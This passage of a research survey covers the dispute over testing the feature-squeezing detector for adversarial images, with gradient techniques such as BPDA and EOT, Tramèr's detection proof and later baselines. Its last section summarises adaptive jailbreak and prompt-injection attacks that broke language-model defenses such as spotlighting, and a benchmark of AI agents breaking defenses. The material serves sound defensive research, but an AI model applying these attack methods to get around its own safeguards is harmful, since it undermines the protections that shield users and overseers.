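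The case against the detector is stronger on CIFAR-10. Untargeted EAD at κ = 50 had an average L2 distortion of 1.55, or about 7 steps on the 255-step scale for a typical color value, although the most altered value in each picture moved by about 53 steps on average. The adaptive attack by He and colleagues stayed under a much stricter score limit with a distortion of only 0.601. The comparison is rough because they attacked a different classifier and a detector without non-local means, but it suggests that an adaptive attack on the published color detector could have succeeded with less distortion than the static attacks.

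### The authors' public positions

The authors' confidence in feature squeezing varied with the setting. In *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, a talk at Stanford in September 2017, Evans, Xu and Qi (2017) gave early rerun figures of 64%, 41% and 21%. They also conjectured that for any attack that keeps its changes within a set distance, some squeezer accurately detects the resulting images. They reasoned that if two images are close enough, some simplification will turn them into the same image.

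Even if the conjecture is true, it helps a defender little, because the right squeezer may depend on the attack and the defender has to choose before seeing it. Evans and colleagues suggested choosing squeezers at random to offset this. By August 2019, Evans had added the word "vacuous" to the conjecture's title (Evans, 2019, *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*). He may have meant that the conjecture doesn't restrict what counts as a squeezer. For example, a squeezer that turned every handwritten 4 into the same clean 4 would satisfy it, but anyone who could build one would already have a perfect classifier.

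Xu and colleagues were more cautious in the NDSS paper, where they conceded that feature squeezing is "not immune to adversarial adaptation" but maintained that it makes the attacker's task considerably harder. In Xu's slides for the conference in February 2018, they went further and concluded that the method "gives advantages to the defense side" in the arms race with adaptive attackers. The evidence for that advantage came from the MNIST experiments, where the adaptive search was weaker than an ordinary attack with a higher confidence setting.

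Xu and his colleagues did not reply directly to Sharma and Chen in their later summaries of the work. Xu defended his dissertation on April 15, 2019. The abstract, which Qi's research group published in *Weilin’s PhD Defense* (QData, 2019), calls feature squeezing effective against "many algorithms" and does not mention the stronger attacks. Slides for a talk by Qi eight days later repeated the rerun's success rates and the claim of a defender's advantage, again without mentioning Sharma and Chen. Nor did He and his colleagues revisit the published detector. His dissertation restates the 2017 attack with the old threshold of 0.3076.

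By then Xu's research had moved toward guarantees. The last part of his dissertation combines simple preprocessing with certified training, which trains a network so that a mathematical proof can rule out any successful attack within a given distance. In his 2019 lecture, Evans raised the possibility of guarantees for detectors too. He proposed counting a defense as failing on an image if any undetected adversarial example exists within the chosen distance, even if no attack has found it. To check this, he described translating the network into linear constraints, some with yes-or-no variables, so that a solver could cover every permitted change at once.

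## What the dispute showed about testing defenses

Warren He and colleagues wanted researchers to test a defense with strong attacks designed with that defense in mind. Sharma and Chen wanted attacks to be as strong as possible while the images still look right. Xu and colleagues wanted researchers to state a limit on how much an attack may distort an image.

A single attack can meet all three demands, but none of the tests in the dispute did. Warren He and colleagues attacked the preliminary detector adaptively and kept the changes as small as they could, but they set no limit on their size. Sharma and Chen raised the strength of attacks that ignored the detector. The rerun by Xu and colleagues took the detector into account, but its search was weak, and they applied the limit only after the search finished.

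The demands conflict over which altered images should count. People can disagree about whether a digit looks right. A numerical limit is easier to check, but whether an image passes depends on how the change is measured. The EAD digits that evaded the detector typically had a pixel that changed by more than 0.9, far beyond an L∞ limit of 0.3, yet the average untargeted one would have met an L2 limit of 4.

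### Ten other detectors

Other detectors of the time failed in much the same way. In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that they had evaded ten detectors from seven papers. Feature squeezing was not among the ten, though one of them relied on blurring. Against CW2 images made without regard to the detector, six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. Against attacks made with full knowledge of each detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

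One of the ten detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, was a classifier with an additional class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of adversarial digits from a static CW2 attack. When Carlini and Wagner aimed CW2 at the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. A detector that catches nearly every static attack can therefore add almost no protection against an adaptive one.

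Carlini and Wagner also warned against testing only on MNIST, which seemed to have different security properties from CIFAR-10. The results for feature squeezing fit that warning, since the changes an attack needed were much less visible in color photographs than in images of digits.

### Gradients through rounding and randomness

A gradient attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the gradient is useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients being missing, misleading or random. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, without exceeding the distortion limit each defense's designers had set.

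Two of their techniques are directly relevant to feature squeezing. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with steps such as rounding that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the classifier on the rounded image as usual, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly when computing the gradient from the output back to the pixels. The simplest choice is to treat the rounded image as if it were the original.

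Suppose 1-bit rounding turns a pixel value of 0.30 into 0. With BPDA, the optimizer can compute whether a brighter pixel in the rounded copy would help the attack. If so, it brightens the original pixel a little at each step. The rounded copy doesn't change until the original pixel crosses 0.5, when the rounded pixel turns white. Warren He and colleagues had to find such changes by luck, whereas BPDA would have guided the search toward them.

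The approximation works best when squeezing changes the image very little. Rounding to 5 bits moves a color value by at most 0.016, so ignoring the rounding when computing gradients should do little harm to the attack. Rounding to 1 bit can move a pixel by 0.5, so it might be better to replace the rounding with an S-shaped curve centered on the cutoff when computing gradients. BPDA could also handle non-local means, because the attacker only has to run the filter, not compute its gradient.

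The second technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), handles randomized defenses. At each step the attacker draws several random versions of the defense, computes a gradient for each and follows the average. Against the randomized cutoff that Xu and colleagues tried, a pixel at 0.52 turns white in about 63% of draws, so following the average would tend to push it further from the middle. EOT would need BPDA here, because the gradient through rounding is zero for every cutoff and so the average is also zero. Xu and colleagues' own attack on three cutoffs was a rough version of the same idea that used fixed values instead of new random draws.

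A convincing test of the published detector would combine these techniques with a distortion limit that applies throughout the search. Neither the rerun nor Sharma and Chen's experiments did this, and Athalye and colleagues did not study feature squeezing. They used an L∞ limit of 0.031, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, for most of the CIFAR-10 defenses they studied. Sharma and Chen's I-FGSM attack got every CIFAR-10 image past the published detector, but with an average change of 0.070, more than twice that limit.

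Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients. One is that an attack with no distortion limit succeeds less than 100% of the time, as happened in the rerun. Another is that attackers without access to the network do better than attackers with full access. EAD's advantage over the rerun closely parallels this second sign, since EAD did not use the detector. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they do not cover every case.

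### Why adaptive tests can also mislead

By 2020, nearly all new defenses were published with an adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had undergone some adaptive testing, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defenses had withstood.

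Many earlier tests reused an attack that had broken a previous defense without adapting it to the new one. Others optimized the wrong loss function. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if better values always mean a stronger attack. An optimizer can reach the best possible value of an inconsistent loss function and still fail to produce an adversarial example.

The rerun of the 2017 attack has both problems. Xu and colleagues reused settings that He and colleagues had chosen for a much looser threshold. The rounded copy also gave the optimizer no gradient, so an image could meet all of the optimizer's objectives and still fail because the classifier's output for that copy was different. That flaw mattered less at the old threshold of 0.3076, where an image could pass even if the outputs for it and its rounded copy differed noticeably.

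The penalty on the detection score may also have hindered the 2017 attack, because it compared probabilities instead of the classifier's raw scores. In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner stressed that a loss should use raw scores, because probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude and no single weight suits them all. At a threshold of 0.0029, the optimizer has to close tiny gaps between probabilities already near 0 or 1, where the gradient is often very small. Sharma and Chen's confidence margin uses raw scores, which may help explain why it did better.

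The 1% success rate at an L∞ limit of 0.3 came from clipping finished images. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack for fixed limits, avoids this problem. It resembles BIM but starts from a random point and brings the image back within the limit after each step, so later steps can make other changes when the limit blocks one.

Xu's team still did more to test their defense than most designers did in 2017, when adaptive tests were rare, and they published attack success rates that count against their detector. But their attack was poorly adapted, so its results only weakly support their claim that the method favors the defender.

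### What robust detection would imply

Xu and colleagues, like many others, regarded detecting adversarial examples as easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. He counts a detector as robust on an image x if it accepts x and classifies it correctly, and also rejects or correctly classifies every altered image within a distance ε of x. Evans had proposed a similar standard in his 2019 lecture.

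From such a detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects an image and withstands changes up to ε/2. Given an altered image x′ within ε/2 of x, the classifier first runs the detector and, if the detector accepts x′, returns its label. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is that close. Any accepted image z satisfies

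‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector never accepts a wrong label within ε of x, so the label of z must be correct.

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including L1, L2 and L∞. The resulting classifier is impractical because its search could take impossibly long, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues, with evidence but not a proof, that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. If he is right, a detector that far outperforms the best classifiers at half the distance would amount to a breakthrough in classification.

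Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. For the ImageNet version of feature squeezing, he estimated from the reported rates that the detector would handle at least 67% of images correctly at an L2 limit of 1.0. The best classifier was correct on 54% at a limit of 0.5.

This comparison treats success against fixed attacks as an estimate of success against the worst attack. The gap suggests that a strong adaptive attack would lower the 67% on ImageNet considerably, though it doesn't prove Xu and colleagues wrong, because they did not claim that their static rates would hold against every attacker. This indirect evidence is useful because Warren He and colleagues, Sharma and Chen, and the rerun by Xu and colleagues did not test the ImageNet version.

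The same paper also shows why stating a distortion limit is not enough. Raghuram and colleagues had reported that their MNIST detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks within an L2 limit of 8.9. Tramèr pointed out that this limit is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could stay within it by replacing a 4 with a genuine 9, so the attack in that test must have been weak.

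### Feature squeezing as a baseline

Researchers still use feature squeezing as a baseline for new detectors, though comparing detectors serves a different purpose from trying to break them. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues set out to compare eight detectors on four datasets, noting that Carlini and Wagner had broken ten detectors without comparing their performance.

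Two recent papers test feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 image classifier. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, used attacks with an L∞ limit of 2/255 and measured the share of adversarial images each detector caught. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, measured accuracy on clean and adversarial images together. If half of their images were clean, an accuracy of 86% means the detector caught at least 72% of the adversarial ones. The last column gives this minimum for each attack.

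| Static attack | Li and Shoukry: detected | Kaul and colleagues: accuracy | Kaul and colleagues: implied minimum detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5% | 60.9% | 22% |
| PGD | 100% | 74.4% | 49% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 14% | 86.0% | 72% |

The two papers disagree sharply about Carlini and Wagner's attack. Li and Shoukry's results also conflict with the original tests, in which Xu and colleagues caught only about half of the BIM images on CIFAR-10, at the same L∞ distortion of 2/255, and at least 97% of those from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack. Differences in the classifier, the threshold or the attack settings could explain these conflicts. Li and Shoukry's figures for feature squeezing are all whole percentages, unlike those for their own detector, which suggests that they used a small sample.

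Neither paper tested feature squeezing against adaptive attacks. Kaul and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their own detector, which lowered its detection rate to between 84% and 90%, but they compared it with feature squeezing only on static attacks. A low detection rate on static attacks, such as 5% for FGSM, shows that a detector misses even attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but a high rate doesn't show how well it would detect attacks that were.

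The results of static tests also still depend on how strong the attack is. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a detector for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, using Carlini and Wagner's attack with a confidence setting of 0. Xu and colleagues had avoided such a low setting in 2017 because it produces images that are easy to reject.

### Language models and automated attackers

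Carlini and Tramèr have since made the same case about defenses for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), they and twelve co-authors tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful material from a model, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in text the model reads. They report that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

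Spotlighting, a defense for language models, marks the untrusted text in a prompt so that the model can recognize it and ignore any instructions inside it. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of language model defenses worse than it was for image defenses a decade earlier, because many researchers reuse lists of old attack prompts or run generic attacks unchanged.

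Testing defenses for language models also raises problems that did not come up in the feature squeezing dispute. Gradient methods work well on images but are unreliable on text, where skilled people often find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues therefore added a contest with more than 500 participants, who beat the defenses in every scenario they tried. The argument over distortion largely disappears, since a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any original text. Computing power may still limit the attacker, but Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a large amount of it, because they do not consider a defense secure if a day of computing on a cluster of processors can break it.

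Adaptive testing takes expert work, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that it could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI agents could do it. They gave agents the code of 51 defenses from 46 papers and counted an attack as successful if it cut a defense's accuracy to less than half. In March 2025 the best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defenses that had been rewritten as clear teaching exercises. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are a baseline rather than a measure of what agents can do now.

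The feature squeezing paper is one of the 46 papers, and the benchmark sets L∞ limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The original dispute lacked this kind of test, but Carlini and colleagues list no result for feature squeezing by name. Their agents often stalled on steps without a usable gradient, an obstacle that rounding had also posed in 2017. The agents also failed on all 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version lacks.
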